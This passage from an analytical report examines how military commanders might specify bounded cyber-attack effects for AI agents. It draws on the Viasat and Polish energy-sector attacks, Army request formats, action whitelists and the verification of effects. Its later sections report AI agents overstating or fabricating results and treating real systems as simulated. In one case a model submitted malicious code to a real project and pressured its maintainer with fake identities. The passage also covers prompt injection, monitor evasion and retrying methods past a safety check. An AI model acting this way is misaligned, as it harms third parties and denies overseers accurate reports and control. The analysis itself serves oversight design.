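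Reconnecting the turbines took far longer than stabilising the network. On 22 March, nearly four weeks after the attack, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reported that Enercon had reconnected more than 95 percent of the turbines by 19 April. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems says the company replaced damaged hardware in some turbines and moved other wind farms to mobile networks.

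Enercon called its loss "collateral damage" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022). Someone who had studied only the modem would have predicted a fault that a reset could fix. They would also have needed to know where the modems were and what their owners used them for to predict eight weeks of work for a turbine company.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, says the attackers damaged controllers at the substations that link the farms to the grid. Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska adds that the national power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks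 Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) reports that the attack affected an estimated 1.2 gigawatts of generating capacity.

Other accounts also say that the attack affected equipment but not the power supply. The security company Dragos, quoted by The Record, said that the attackers had disabled key equipment "beyond repair" without causing any power cuts. A US government alert, quoted by CyberScoop, says that production continued while the operator could not monitor or control the sites as intended.

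One part of the attack comes close to a controlled comparison. The attackers used the same data-erasing program at some of the farms and at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. The program damaged data on the farms' computers, but security software at the plant detected and blocked it. By the lexicon's definition, the blocked program misfired, although nothing was wrong with it. Some of the other farm computers escaped because the attackers could not get into them, which is a failure of access rather than effect.

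It later emerged that generation had not continued everywhere. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack that morning on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers stopped several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

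This is the lucky nine-in-ten case from the depot example. Without those backups, the staff would presumably have had to spend midwinter rebuilding the control programs or getting them from a supplier. The attackers also damaged another controller, which they had used to get into the plant, and nobody could revive it.

### One attack, several labels

Stuxnet's label depended on whether the target was one centrifuge or a stand of them. The attacks on Viasat and the Polish sites pose the same problem on a larger scale, because an analyst can describe each attack by its effect on a component, on the service it provided, on the mission that relied on the service, or on society. The table applies the Joint Chiefs' terms to each.

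| What one examines | Viasat, 2022 | Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Modems disrupted, since a reset could restore them | Controllers destroyed, if "beyond repair" is accurate | Several controllers disrupted, one destroyed |
| Service | Broadband degraded across the network, disrupted for the customers cut off | Remote control disrupted | Steam turbine disrupted |
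| Mission | Ukrainian communications degraded, by one official's account | No denial of power generation | Joint production of heat and power disrupted |
| Society | No reported denial of electricity from the turbines | No denial of electricity | No denial of heat or electricity |

The entry on Ukrainian communications is the weakest. CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. The phrase does not indicate which units lost contact, for how long, or whether they had radios and landlines to fall back on.

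At the Polish farms, the label is milder for society than for the component, but the pattern can reverse. Briefly disrupting a respirator's computer can kill the patient. A commander may also want a mild effect on the components to have a severe effect on the mission, such as a short stoppage that makes a depot miss a convoy.

An order that forbids an agent to "destroy" needs to specify what it must not destroy. If the ban covers components, the agent may not ruin even a cheap controller that the adversary could replace in an hour. If the ban covers only the service, the agent could ruin hundreds of controllers as long as the service eventually resumed. Effect orders usually name a service or a mission, but the agent mostly acts on components, so it has to work out how the two are related.

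### Effects that spread

Enercon's turbines lost contact because they relied on the same satellite network as thousands of customers in Ukraine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such knock-on results cascading effects. These effects can spread down to systems that depend on the target, sideways to its peers or up to larger systems, sometimes through links the planners had not noticed.

USSTRATCOM numbers the effects that follow from a weapon's action. The action directly causes a first-order effect, which causes a second-order effect, and so on. In the Viasat attack, the attackers overwrote the modems' memory. The first-order effect was that the modems could not connect, the second was that customers lost broadband, and the third was that Enercon lost remote control of its turbines. USSTRATCOM's staff note that a cyber weapon's first-order effects are always virtual, but physical effects can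 follow from the second order onwards. They also warn that operators may have no way of knowing about some of these effects.

Effects spread most easily through services that many systems share. Easttom lists sign-in services, remote-management tools, software updates and industrial control networks. Suppose the depot's ordering system uses a sign-in service that also serves 30 other systems, including a clinic's. An agent that disabled the sign-in service would stop the depot as ordered, but it would also prevent the clinic's staff from logging in. If the planners' map has a 5 percent chance of missing each of the 30 systems, there is a 79 percent chance that it misses at least one.

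A cascade stops when it reaches a system that can operate without the one before it. The turbines could regulate themselves, and the Polish grid had enough power from other sources. These fallbacks were outside the equipment that the attackers damaged, so forecasting the effect would have required information about systems well beyond the target.

Effects can also combine. The Joint Chiefs call the result a compounding effect, and USSTRATCOM points out that planners may deliberately use two weapons to achieve what neither could alone. Effects can also combine by accident. Suppose two depots cover each other's orders in an emergency, and two agents each have permission to disrupt a different one for six hours. Either stoppage alone would only slow deliveries. But if the agents cannot communicate to warn each other, both might act on the same night, which would stop deliveries even though each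 agent had kept to its order.

The smaller Polish plant shared a private mobile network with a wind farm, and the attackers used it to move from the farm to the plant. In this case, the shared network spread access rather than an effect. An agent that follows connections in the same way may reach a system that nobody surveyed, where any estimate of what its actions will do is close to a guess.

### Can better intelligence solve the problem?

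In principle, good intelligence could remove much of this uncertainty. The Joint Chiefs want target folders to record details such as hardware and software configurations, so that planners can match a capability to the target. If the folder also covered backups and connections, the probability of each effect might be close to 0 or 1, and planners would know which actions would disrupt that depot. *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities* (Carvelli, 2018), which calls for giving operational commanders more authority over cyber attacks, argues that estimates of collateral damage are becoming more accurate as the use of cyber weapons spreads.

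The main objection is that a target can change between the survey and the action. Carvelli concedes that networks "constantly and rapidly change" and that second- and third-order effects are hard to foresee. Easttom says updates and small configuration changes can outpace the planning of an operation. He says technology often changes within days, while institutions often take weeks or months to decide. The Joint Chiefs accept that a commander never has perfect awareness of cyberspace and should treat the gaps as a risk.

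The value of a survey therefore declines with time. Suppose a perfect survey finds working backups at 20 depots. Each day, a working backup has a 0.5 percent chance of failing, and a failed one has a 4.5 percent chance of being repaired. In the long run, these rates leave 10 percent of depots without a backup, as in the earlier example. The chance that a depot has no working backup t days after the survey is

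0.1 × (1 − 0.95ᵗ)

Erasing all 20 systems one day after the survey carries about a 10 percent risk of destroying at least one. The risk rises to 31 percent after four days and 81 percent after 30 days, which is not much lower than the 88 percent risk with no survey.

A four-day gap between reconnaissance and attack is realistic. The attackers at the smaller Polish plant explored its network from 18 to 25 December and acted on 29 December. Most of what they tried on the controllers worked, which suggests that a week of reconnaissance can be quite effective. But they failed to reach some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska. They also evidently either didn't account for how quickly staff could reload the controllers or didn't mind.

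An AI agent can survey a target and act on it within seconds, which in the example would remove nearly all of the risk that comes from delay. The agent could still miss an offline backup or a clinic's dependence on the sign-in service, because these may not be visible from inside the depot's network. The commander and the lawyers will also have approved the operation based on an earlier survey. If the agent finds that the depot has changed, it has better information than they do, but they have not approved an attack on the depot as it now is.

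An agent can also change its method to suit what it finds. USSTRATCOM's staff were sceptical about operators modifying weapons mid-mission. They thought it was probably impossible to train people to do this, and that operators might use a modified weapon without anyone retesting it. AI models may have largely overcome the first obstacle, but the second remains, because when an agent uses a new method, nobody has tested its effects.

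Carvelli also proposes limiting operational commanders to attacks whose effects can be reversed if the forecast is wrong. This seems a better safeguard than intelligence alone, because it limits the worst case. In his example, the United States could encrypt key programs at North Korea's oil refineries, interrupt fuel supplies to the military and to farms, and decrypt the programs later.

Whether an effect is reversible also depends on the state of the target. The Viasat modems were fully restorable, but if the attackers had promised to restore them, they would have had to get tens of thousands of devices reset, some of them in wind turbines, after those devices had lost their connection to the network.

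## Turning an effect order into permitted actions

Erasing an ordering system may disrupt one depot and destroy another, so the effect word alone doesn't determine which actions an agent may take. Armed forces already face a similar problem, because a ground commander who wants a cyber effect usually doesn't know how to produce it. The US Army uses a standard request form and a four-step targeting process to get from the request to a method.

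### The cyber effects request format

Army corps and smaller formations don't have their own teams for offensive cyber operations, so they request support using the cyber effects request format. The U.S. Army's *Cyberspace Operations and Electromagnetic Warfare* (2021), which replaced its 2017 field manual, describes the format field by field. Part one identifies the requesting unit. Part two describes the operation that the effect would support, including the mission, the commander's intent and the desired end state. Part three covers the target and the effect, and comes closest to an effect order. The table shows part three's main fields, with entries for a depot whose ordering system shares a rented server with a pharmacy.

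| Field | What the unit enters | Depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Scheduled, if the time is known; on-call, if a trigger event is known | Scheduled |
| Priority | Emergency, priority or routine | Priority |
| Desired effect | Deny, degrade, disrupt, destroy or manipulate | Disrupt |
| Timing | Under 96 hours, 96 hours to 90 days, or over 90 days | Under 96 hours |
| Target function | The main function and any others known | Taking supply orders |
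| Target significance | Why the target matters to the enemy | Front-line units order ammunition through it |
| Target details | Devices, number of users, friendly actors, neighbouring devices | Rented server; a pharmacy uses the same host |
| Concept of operations | Task, purpose, method and end state | Hold up resupply before a dawn attack |
| Expectation statement | Predicted impact, recovery time, advantages and drawbacks, enemy reaction | Resupply slips by half a day; staff may switch to radio |

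A completed request gives an agent much more information than the word "disrupt" alone. It includes the function's purpose, how the enemy's loss of it would help, and a forecast of how long the enemy would take to recover.

The form also has gaps. The unit estimates the "degree of impact" on the enemy's wider system, but there is no field for the level of denial. The manual does not specify whether the timing bands refer to how soon the unit needs the effect or how long it should last. If they refer to duration, a six-hour stop and a three-day stop look the same on the form. It also has no field for reversibility or for effects that must not happen, although units send lists of prohibited and restricted targets with the request. In the 2017 edition, the U.S. Army told planners to identify the risks of collateral damage, discovery, attribution and harm to friendly networks, but in an annex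 to the unit's overall operation order, not on the form.

The verbs in the request and the expectation statement also don't quite match. A unit can request destruction or manipulation, but the expectation statement describes what happens if the function is "neutralized, delayed, disrupted, or degraded". An officer who wants the depot's records destroyed therefore has to forecast the results of those effects instead.

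Human staffs can tolerate these gaps because the request has to pass through several headquarters, which gives several people a chance to ask what the unit means by "disrupt". Each headquarters checks whether its own forces could produce the effect and whether the request conflicts with other operations. In 2017, staff entered the form in US Cyber Command's portal. By 2021, the command no longer accepted the form, and the headquarters in charge of land forces had to convert it into a general request for support. The U.S. Army warns that approval may take longer than for other weapons.

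### Decide, detect, deliver, assess

The Army matches capabilities to effects in four steps:

- **Decide.** Staff choose the targets whose loss would help most, and the effect they want on each. They also settle what level of effectiveness counts as success, who will judge it, what to do if the attack fails and who may order that.
- **Detect.** Intelligence staff locate and track the target. Before anyone attacks, the targeting team must have set its measures of performance and effectiveness.
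- **Deliver.** The force attacks according to the plan once it has confirmed the target's identity and location.
- **Assess.** Staff compare the results with the measures and recommend attacking again, continuing or stopping.

A corps or brigade's cyber staff cannot choose the capability alone and must ask higher headquarters and joint cyber units what is available, feasible and suitable. The team that carries out the attack then tailors the capability to the target. Specialists therefore decide the actions quite late in the process, and no step converts an effect word such as "degrade" into a list of actions.

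An AI agent would detect, deliver and assess in a loop, perhaps dozens of times an hour. People would have to answer the questions under "decide" before launch. The question about failure is probably the most important, because when an attack fails, the Army has somebody with known authority to decide what happens next, whereas an agent out of contact has only its order to go by.

### What an agent's order would have to state

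Suppose the commander wants to stop the depot's ordering service for six hours from midnight, reversibly and without affecting the pharmacy. The table expresses this as fields that an agent, and a program checking the agent, could use. The legal classification, release authority and highest acceptable collateral level would appear alongside these fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target function | Accepting supply orders from army units |
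| Level | At most 1 percent of attempted orders succeed |
| Start and stop | Level holds from 00:00 to 05:40; orders succeed normally again by 06:00 |
| Restoration | The agent restores the service; depot staff must also be able to; no records lost |
| Excluded effects | The pharmacy's speed and error rate stay within their usual range; none of its data changes; no physical damage |
| Network limits | The ordering service on one named host; the agent enters no other system and does not copy itself |
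| Evidence of success | Test orders fail during the stop and succeed after it; test requests to the pharmacy succeed throughout |
| If the fields conflict | Protect the pharmacy first, restoration second and the level of denial last |

The entries "stopped until 06:00" and "working from 06:00" leave no time to restart the service and check it. If that takes 20 minutes, the commander has to either end the denial 20 minutes early or accept the service coming back late. The order above ends the denial early.

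At a level of 99 percent, up to 17 requests could still succeed between midnight and 05:40, when units send about 1,700 at a rate of 300 an hour. If one of those is the urgent request for ammunition, the operation will have failed in its purpose despite reaching the ordered level. A commander who wants particular requests blocked should say so.

"No effect on the pharmacy" cannot be satisfied literally, because anything the agent runs on a shared host uses some of that host's processing power. The order needs a threshold, and the pharmacy's normal variation is a sensible one. If the pharmacy usually answers 99 percent of requests within a second, it should still do so that night.

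The entry on evidence follows the Army's distinction between performance and effectiveness. An agent's report of "service suspended" shows that it performed a task, but only a failed supply order shows that the depot lost anything.

Finally, the fields can conflict, so the agent needs to know which ones take priority. The ranking above puts the level of denial last because a commander can usually try again after a failed disruption, but can't undo a night of lost service at the pharmacy. Another commander might rank the fields differently, for instance if aircraft were already on their way. The person who signs the order should decide the ranking and include it, because otherwise the agent has to decide.

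### A fixed list of action classes

Even a complete order needs a mechanism that limits what the agent can do. One design is a fixed list of allowed action classes, enforced by the program that connects the model to its tools. The program checks each tool call against the list before any tool runs. Each rule can have a trigger (a call to stop a service), a condition (the call targets the named service and the time is past midnight) and a response (allow the call, refuse it or refer it to a person).

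The best argument for a fixed list is that it does not depend on the model's judgement. Lawyers can read it before launch and testers can try to get round it. If no available tool can erase data, the agent cannot erase the depot's data even if it wrongly believes the depot has backups.

However, approving a class of actions does not approve their effects. An experiment on defence offers some evidence of this. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 contests on Hack The Box, a security training platform. In each contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defenders were supposed to repair flaws while keeping their services available. They repaired at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 cases (54.3 percent), but did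 so with full availability in only 11 (23.9 percent).

A list that allowed "repair" would have permitted the repairs in all 25 cases. The repair did not always cause the loss of availability. For example, an agent might break the machine's remote-login settings, which were out of scope. A narrow list could block that, but not a proper repair that happened to take a service down.

Classifying the actions is also difficult. An agent's most useful tool is often the ability to write and run its own programs, and nobody can classify "run a program" without working out what the program does. The designers can instead offer only narrow tools, such as one that suspends a named service. This makes the list much easier to enforce, but it gives up the adaptability that makes an agent attractive.

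Permitted actions can also combine to produce a larger effect. Suspending one service may be harmless, but an agent that suspends every service on a host has in effect shut the host down. The list therefore needs to limit combinations of actions as well as single actions.

### A limit on predicted effects

A second design would let the agent use any method, provided that the predicted effects stay within the order. Before each action a, a predictor looks at the target state s and estimates the chance of an excluded effect. The program allows the action only if

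P(excluded effect | a, s) ≤ r

where r is the highest risk the commander will accept.

Judging each step by its predicted effects regulates what the commander cares about, and it can cover methods that the list's author never imagined. It would let the agent delete its own temporary files, which a ban on erasing data might not, and would stop it from restarting a service that the pharmacy turns out to need. Army officers already make such predictions in the expectation statement, though once per operation rather than once per step.

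Predictions can of course be wrong, since the target state is uncertain. But even a fairly accurate predictor causes trouble if r applies to each action separately. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the agent takes 60 actions, each carrying exactly that risk independently of the others. The chance of affecting the pharmacy at least once is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

To keep the total at 1 percent, each action could carry a risk of only about 0.017 percent, and probably no one could estimate risks that small in an unfamiliar network. It would make more sense to give the agent a risk budget for the whole operation and subtract each action's risk from it as the agent acts.

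Retries make this worse. Suppose every available method is too dangerous, and the predictor wrongly passes one dangerous method in ten. If the errors are independent, an agent that proposes ten different methods has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a persistent agent keeps looking for a method that the program will accept. It would help to count refusals and have the agent call a person or give up after a few.

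If the model that plans the attack also predicts its effects, the plan and the prediction may miss the same things. An agent that has not noticed the pharmacy will neither avoid it nor predict harm to it. A separate predictor with its own survey of the host is safer, but surveying a fragile server can itself crash it.

### Plain-language intent

The simplest design is to tell the model what the commander wants and rely on it to interpret the instructions. Balassone and colleagues published the written instructions, or prompt, that they gave their attacking agents. The prompt lists four objectives: get into the machine, retrieve one marked file, gain full control and retrieve another. It forbids the agent to carry out denial-of-service attacks, destroy system files, or use brute force to find credentials or directories. It ends by reminding the agent that time is short and telling it to "Use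 the quickest methods."

This was a reasonable prompt for its purpose. The platform's operator had given permission and the targets were practice machines.

The argument for plain language is that it can cover situations nobody listed, as a commander's intent can. A list protects the depot's fire alarms only if somebody remembered to include them. Stating the purpose also helps an agent to stop. If the convoy has already left, a model given the aim may infer that closing the depot would achieve nothing.

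The published prompt also shows how much such wording leaves open. A pharmacy's database is not normally a "system file", so on a literal reading the agent may erase it. The prompt does not mention encryption. "Denial of service" could mean only flooding or overloading a system, or it could mean stopping a service by any method. Most people would read the restrictions broadly, and a good model might too, but a commander could not be sure beforehand that it would. The instruction to be quick can also conflict with the restrictions, and the prompt does not state which takes priority.

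The Army couldn't simply reuse it either. An order to stop the depot's ordering service is an order to deny service, so the first restriction would forbid the whole operation. The restriction would have to become something like "deny this service and no other", which would again require the fields for target function and excluded effects.

An intrusion agent also reads text that its adversary controls. The depot's staff could leave a file containing instructions for any AI model that opens it, a trick known as prompt injection. Balassone and colleagues cite this risk as one reason to test agents against live opponents. If the trick works, a rule enforced outside the model still holds, but the model may stop following an intent stated only in its instructions. Only tests can show whether models follow their operator's instructions when nobody is trying to trick them.

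The designs fail in different places, so it seems sensible to combine them. The fixed list would limit what the agent may do, and the effect check could refuse an action on the list. The model could use the commander's intent to rule out more actions, but never to add one. This combination would cause more refusals and so more failed orders. If the order is to stop work at one depot for six hours, failure would probably do little harm. If it is to attack a radar that is about to guide missiles at friendly aircraft, a needless refusal could lead to deaths, and a commander might reasonably accept looser limits.

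### ATT&CK as a vocabulary

The names for action classes could come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how intruders behave. MITRE, an American nonprofit, started it in 2013 for research on detecting intruders already inside Windows business networks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. ATT&CK separates tactics, an intruder's reasons for acting, from techniques, the methods used. The Impact tactic covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data. MITRE lists 15 techniques under it, including service stop, network denial of service, data encryption, data destruction, disk wipe and firmware corruption.

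MITRE ATT&CK's list of impact techniques is a good starting vocabulary because security staff already know it and MITRE updates it twice a year. But it records behaviour, and its classes don't specify the level of an effect, its duration or which neighbouring systems to protect. Some classes also include both temporary and permanent effects, which is the most important distinction here. For example, "Data Encrypted for Impact" covers attackers who keep the key, which makes the loss temporary, and attackers who never save it, which makes the loss permanent. A list of permitted actions would have to split that class.

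MITRE's catalogue of techniques relies mainly on public reports of incidents. It is therefore safer to use it to define which classes of action are permitted than which are forbidden, because a ban on every listed technique would miss any unreported method. MITRE has a separate Impact category for industrial control systems, which also covers the systems' physical surroundings and would suit an order that rules out damage to equipment.

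### OpenC2 as a command language

OpenC2 is a language for the commands one program sends another to defend a network. OASIS, a standards body, published the version described here in 2019, and one of its two editors was a National Security Agency employee. Each command must contain an action and a target, such as "deny" and a particular file. The sender can add times and specify what kind of device should act. If the sender leaves out the device, the result is a "high-level effects-based" command, which closely resembles an effect order because the recipient decides how to achieve the effect.

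The language has 20 actions, including stop, delete, restore and cancel. Profiles specify which actions and targets apply to a given kind of device, much as a permitted-action list would for an agent. A recipient can also reply that it has understood a command but refuses to authorise it, which is a useful option for an agent.

For the depot order, OpenC2's standard arguments cover the start, stop, duration and kind of reply wanted, but not the level of denial, excluded effects or proof that an effect occurred. Users can define extra arguments to fill these gaps. OpenC2 also uses "deny" differently from the military, to mean preventing an event or action from completing, for instance by blocking a connection.

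The defaults are more worrying, because a command with no start or stop time takes effect at once and never ends. This makes sense for a firewall, where a hostile address should stay blocked until somebody decides otherwise. But if an attack order meant to disrupt a system for six hours left out the stop time, the disruption would continue indefinitely.

OASIS's 2024 draft of version 2.0 has the recipient carry out a command under every profile that fits if the sender doesn't specify one and the recipient supports several. That may well suit a defender who wants to block an intruder in two places at once, but an attacker who stopped the ordering service in every available way would have more to undo at 06:00 and would be more likely to affect the pharmacy too.

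Both versions also assume that somebody has already decided the action is warranted and that sender and recipient have the proper authority. OpenC2 could carry the commander's decision to an agent, but it doesn't help the commander make that decision.

### Undo

The simplest way to undo a change is to restore a copy saved beforehand. Balassone and colleagues told their defending agents to back up every file before changing it, and in one match an agent copied a risky script before replacing it with a safer version. A program outside the model could enforce this practice by blocking any change until the agent has recorded how to reverse it.

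That works well for defenders, who own their machines. The agents in the contest had full administrator access to their machines throughout. But an intruder may lose access halfway through, and the depot's staff can alter or delete any copy left on the depot's server.

An undo for a shared host also has to reverse the agent's changes one by one and leave everything else alone. OpenC2's "restore" action returns a system to a previously known state, which can erase other people's work. Suppose the agent saved the state of the whole host at midnight and restored it at 06:00. If the pharmacy had entered 40 prescriptions an hour in between, it would lose all 240.

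### Six hours at the depot

The table applies the order to ten broad classes. "Permitted" still means within the order's times, network limits and exclusions.

| Action class | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the ordering service | Permitted | Stops the named function and leaves its records in place; agent or staff can restart it |
| Blocking traffic to the service | Conditional | Only if the block spares the pharmacy's traffic and expires without the agent |
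| Locking users' accounts | Conditional | Only accounts used for ordering alone; automated orders may still get through |
| Encrypting the ordering data | Conditional | Only with a person's fresh approval, a tested key held at headquarters and enough time to unlock |
| Flooding the host with traffic | Barred | The pharmacy uses the same connection |
| Shutting down the host | Barred | The pharmacy goes down too |
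| Altering orders | Barred | False records would outlast the six hours |
| Erasing data | Barred | Restoration might depend on backups that the attacker does not control |
| Disabling backups and recovery | Barred | Removes the depot's own means of restoration |
| Damaging firmware or equipment | Barred | Restarting or unlocking cannot repair it, and the pharmacy shares the host |

Encryption is the hardest case to decide. Data encrypted with a tested key can be restored, so the effect word alone does not rule encryption out. But if the ordering data comes to 2 terabytes and the host can process 200 megabytes a second, encrypting it takes about 2 hours 47 minutes, and so does decrypting it. Together they would take more than five and a half of the six hours and keep the shared disk busy all night, which the pharmacy might notice. A small database would avoid this problem. Even then, suspending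 the service gets the same result without touching the data, so the agent should have to explain to a person why suspension is not enough.

Of the barred classes, disabling recovery is probably the one the agent will have the strongest reason to use, because it would make the stoppage easier to maintain. Suppose the depot's staff take 15 minutes to notice each suspension and restart the service, and the agent takes one minute to suspend it again. The service is then down for 15 of every 16 minutes, or about 94 percent of the time, but the order requires 99 percent. The agent could reach 99 percent by preventing restarts, but then the staff could no longer restore the service if the agent disappeared.

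The agent should check whether it can block the ordering traffic separately. If it cannot, because both services use the same connection rules, it has to keep to 94 percent and report the shortfall, or ask for a new order. This is the correct outcome under the ranking in the order, even though the operation does not reach the commander's level.

At 05:40 the agent restarts the service and places a test order. If the staff have disconnected the host from the network by then, the agent can't do this, but the staff can restart the service themselves because suspension left everything in place. Their ability to do so is the main reason to prefer suspension to encryption.

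The list depends on the circumstances as well as the effect word. Without the pharmacy, flooding the connection and shutting down the host would no longer be barred outright. If the pharmacy stayed but the order changed from "disrupt" to "destroy", the commander could allow the agent to erase the ordering data and disable its recovery, provided it left the pharmacy's data alone. Damaging the host would still be barred.

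## Checking the effect, and how AI agents treat limits on harm

Suppose the agent reports at 00:05 that it has suspended the depot's ordering service. Headquarters knows what the agent did, but not whether front-line units' orders are still reaching the depot. A spare machine may have taken over, or clerks may be taking orders by telephone. Someone has to check, and if the agent does, the test it uses will affect how much damage it causes.

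### Performance and effectiveness

US forces use measures of performance to check whether a unit carried out its task, and measures of effectiveness to check whether the target changed in the way the commander wanted. An AI agent that correctly suspends a service nobody uses would meet its measures of performance but not its measures of effectiveness.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that cyber effects can be hard to assess. After an air strike, analysts can start with photographs of the damage. A cyber attack often causes no physical damage, and its indirect effects can be subtle, so finding out what the adversary lost may take a lot of extra intelligence work.

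The agent is a convenient source of that intelligence because it is already inside the network, but its reports may be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's account that November, Claude did most of the work on its own but often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the campaign still compromised several networks.

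That case involved espionage by a 2025 model, so it is only indirect evidence of how a current agent would report on an attack. But a false report could do more harm in an attack. A spy's employer can discover that login details are false by trying them, but a commander who sends troops forward because the agent reported the depot closed may discover the error too late. The Army also wants ECHOTRIBBLE to report seldom, which would give operators fewer chances to catch the error.

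An agent may also misread good evidence while pursuing its task. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises were meant to run offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps.

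This suggests an easy way to improve effects assessment. A fresh copy of the model might judge the results of some test orders more fairly than the agent itself if it were not told what the agent had done. It should probably not see the agent's explanations either. Anthropic found that a monitoring program that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the program concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. The fresh copy would still depend on the agent for accurate results.

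### What an agent can see from inside the network

An agent on the depot's server can see whether the ordering program is running, read its error messages and count the orders that arrive. It can also send test orders to see whether the system accepts them. But it would probably miss orders made by telephone or delivered by hand, and ammunition that has already left under a standing arrangement. The commander needs other sources, such as intercepted radio traffic, to learn whether front-line units are running short.

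Even on the network, a failed test order does not prove that the service has stopped. The agent may have cut its own connection, or the staff may have moved the service to another machine. The staff may also have found the agent and blocked only its access, so that it sees a total stop while the depot works normally. Sending test orders from a second location would help to rule this out, but it would also give the defenders a second intrusion to detect.

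Checking can cause problems of its own. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that even an ordinary network scanner can have catastrophic results in a power plant, because the equipment is so sensitive. At the depot, every test order that succeeds puts a false order in the records, and the agent then has to cancel it.

### Why a percentage is harder to verify than a stop

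One successful test order proves that the service has not stopped completely. Confirming a stop takes more tests, because a partly working service can reject several orders in a row by chance. If a share p of orders still gets through, and each test order has the same chance as a real one, the chance that n test orders all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Ten failures in a row are enough to distinguish a full stop from the loss of 40 percent of orders, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 1 in 10,000. Confirming that the loss is 40 percent takes many more tests, because the agent has to estimate a proportion. For a margin of error e and 95 percent confidence, it needs about

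1.96² × 0.4 × 0.6 / e²

test orders. The table compares several claims that an agent might have to check.

| Claim to check, with 95 percent confidence | Test orders needed |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of orders succeed | 29, all failing |
| At most 1% of orders succeed | 299, all failing |
| 40% of orders fail, give or take 10 points | About 90 |
| 40% of orders fail, give or take 5 points | About 370 |

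A strict level such as 99 percent is therefore nearly as hard to verify as a partial one. At one test order a minute, 299 tests take almost five hours, and the stop at the depot lasts only five hours and 40 minutes. Testing could go faster, but the depot normally receives 300 orders an hour, so a burst of strange ones might attract attention.

Degradation is harder still to check when the depot has spare capacity. Suppose the agent is ordered to cut capacity by 40 percent, and the attack reduces it from 600 orders an hour to 360. If the depot receives only 300 orders an hour, every test order still succeeds. To find the new limit, the agent would have to add more than 60 orders an hour of its own. An agent that only counted failed orders would conclude that the attack had not worked, and might try a stronger attack.

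### The over-delivery argument

Doing more harm to a target than the order called for is over-delivery. A bad measurement can cause it, but there is also a general argument that agents will tend towards it even when they measure correctly. It has four premises:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to do best on the test its operators use to judge it.
2. The test covers only the loss of the function, for example "the service is unavailable".
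3. Destroying the function passes this test more reliably than disrupting it.
4. Nothing else makes destruction costly enough to cancel that advantage.

If all four are true, the agent will lean towards destruction without any malice or mistake in its reasoning.

The claim about reliability is plausible for the depot. If the staff keep restarting the service, the agent can hold it down for only 15 of every 16 minutes. The probability that the service is down at all ten of ten random checks during the night is then (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52 percent. If the agent erases the software and the staff cannot rebuild it before morning, the service will be down at all ten. But an agent with a proper way to hold the service closed would gain nothing by erasing it, so destruction is not always the more reliable choice.

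The premise about the test is the easiest to remove, since the commander can also require the service to be working again at 06:00. Whether this changes the agent's choice depends on the numbers. The restoration numbers below are invented.

| Method | Passes ten checks overnight | Working at 06:00 | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend, then restart | 52% | 99% | 52% |
| Erase without keeping a copy | 100% | 20% | 20% |
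| Save a copy, erase, then put it back | 100% | 70% | 70% |

Adding the restoration test rules out the crudest method, but erasing with a saved copy still scores best. That method leaves a 30 percent chance that the depot stays closed. Under the test, a service that never comes back counts as no worse than one that somebody briefly restarted at 02:00. For suspension to be the better choice here, the commander would have to count a failed restoration as a loss at least 1.6 times as large as the gain from a successful stop. The commander could instead bar erasure outright, if the agent can be relied on to obey.

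The other two premises are about how agents behave. No published experiment seems to have measured how often an agent ordered to disrupt a system destroys it instead. The closest evidence comes from security exercises in which agents attacked people and organisations they should have left alone.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven AI models. Each agent had to solve a task such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise.

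Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

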